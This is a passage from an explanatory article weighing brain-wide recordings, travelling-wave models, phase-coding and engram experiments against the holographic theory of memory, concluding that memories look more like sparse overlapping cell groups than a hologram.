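| Side of the picture | About 0.5% of neurons, mostly in visual areas but also in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain |
| Coming choice of direction | About 4% of neurons, strongest in the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum |
| Speed of the wheel | Decodable from 163 of 201 regions |
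| Reward or error | Decodable from nearly every region |

The figures for the picture and the choice are counts of neurons whose firing differed with that event when the other events in the task were held constant. Much of the reward signal probably comes from licking, which Meshulam and colleagues could not separate from the reward.

Widespread activity does not necessarily mean that a memory is stored widely. A region can receive a signal, pass it on or prepare a movement without storing a record of it, and a region that does store the task may be inactive during the recording. Meshulam and colleagues note earlier studies in which silencing a region with task-related activity had little effect on behaviour. Their recordings also came from trained mice, so the recordings captured the use of what the mice had learned, not its storage.

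### What remains of the wave theory

Early critics of the holographic theory found no steady rhythm in the brain that could serve as a reference beam. In the brain-wide recordings, many regions oscillated in step about ten times a second while mice received water. This rhythm is a poor candidate for a reference beam because it was absent after errors and closely followed the movements of licking.

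There is stronger evidence that other rhythms play a role in memory. In 1993 John O'Keefe and Michael Recce studied place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire in a particular part of a rat's surroundings. As the rat crosses that part, the cell fires earlier in each successive cycle of a rhythm called theta, so the phase of its impulses carries information about the rat's position. In people, Uma Mohan and colleagues reported in 2024 that waves of activity tended to travel from the back of the cortex to the front while patients successfully memorized something, and in the opposite direction while they recalled it.

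Recent models show how travelling waves could store recent inputs. In *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2024), Andy Keller and colleagues built a network whose hidden activity moves along a line of units, so the distance a signal has travelled records how long ago it arrived. When trained to repeat sequences, the network learned faster than a similar one without waves. At any moment, though, each past input occupies its own stretch of the line, so the memory is closer to a local store than to a hologram.

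Mozes Jacobs and colleagues came nearer to Pribram's idea in *Traveling Waves Integrate Spatial Information Through Time* (2025). The units in their network connect only to close neighbours, but waves spread from each unit across the whole image and reflect off the edges of shapes. The history of activity at one point therefore contains information about distant parts of the image. Each part holds something like the whole, but only until the waves die away, because the image is not stored in the weights.

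In the strongest surviving version of holographic memory, a connection between two neurons records the difference between the phases at which they fire. It can later use one phase to restore the other, just as the holographic plate recovers a missing object. One connection can store phase differences from many patterns, and a large random sample of connections would hold a noisy version of all the patterns. Paxton Frady and Friedrich Sommer showed in 2019 that simulated spiking neurons can work this way if their synapses impose suitable delays. Such a network is holographic in the strict sense, and it stores its memories in synapses rather than in the slow voltage patterns Pribram proposed.

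None of the brain experiments directly tests whether synapses store differences in phase. Finding an impulse at a certain phase shows only how a cell represents something at that moment. Marking cells with c-Fos can't reveal stored phase differences either, because the marking window lasts hours or days, while a theta cycle lasts about an eighth of a second.

The engram experiments offer indirect evidence about whether timing matters. Liu and colleagues stimulated the marked cells with brief pulses, and cells that responded fired in time with the light. This must have largely replaced any timing differences the cells had during learning, yet the mice still froze. Recalling fear therefore probably doesn't require precise phases in the dentate gyrus, though cells further along might restore them, and a more detailed memory might depend on them. The pulse rate can still matter, since Roy and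 colleagues could trigger the memory from one hippocampal area with 4 pulses a second but not with 20. A real test of interference storage would scramble the relative timing of the marked cells during learning without changing how much each one fires, then check whether recall fails.

### Sparse sharing without a hologram

Of the five properties that a hologram combines, spread is the clearest in brains, since one memory involves many cells in many regions. Sharing is well supported for cells, because the groups of cells for different places overlap and a concept cell can respond to more than one person. For single synapses, sharing remains largely an inference. Memories can also survive heavy damage. *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity* reports that older memories in the cortex resist local injury. The hibernating mice also kept their memories, but the synapses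 they lost were not a random sample.

There is no good evidence that every large part of the brain, or even of the hippocampus, stores a blurred version of every memory. Activating the cells that represented a harmless chamber did not bring back the memory of a shock, and activating cells in the primary visual cortex did not trigger a fear that could be triggered from nine other regions. Fourier-like codes occur in vision and in the grid cells that track position, but no experiment has found memories stored as Fourier components. The brain's memories look more like those of an Associative Net, which uses small, overlapping groups of cells, than like those of a photographic plate.
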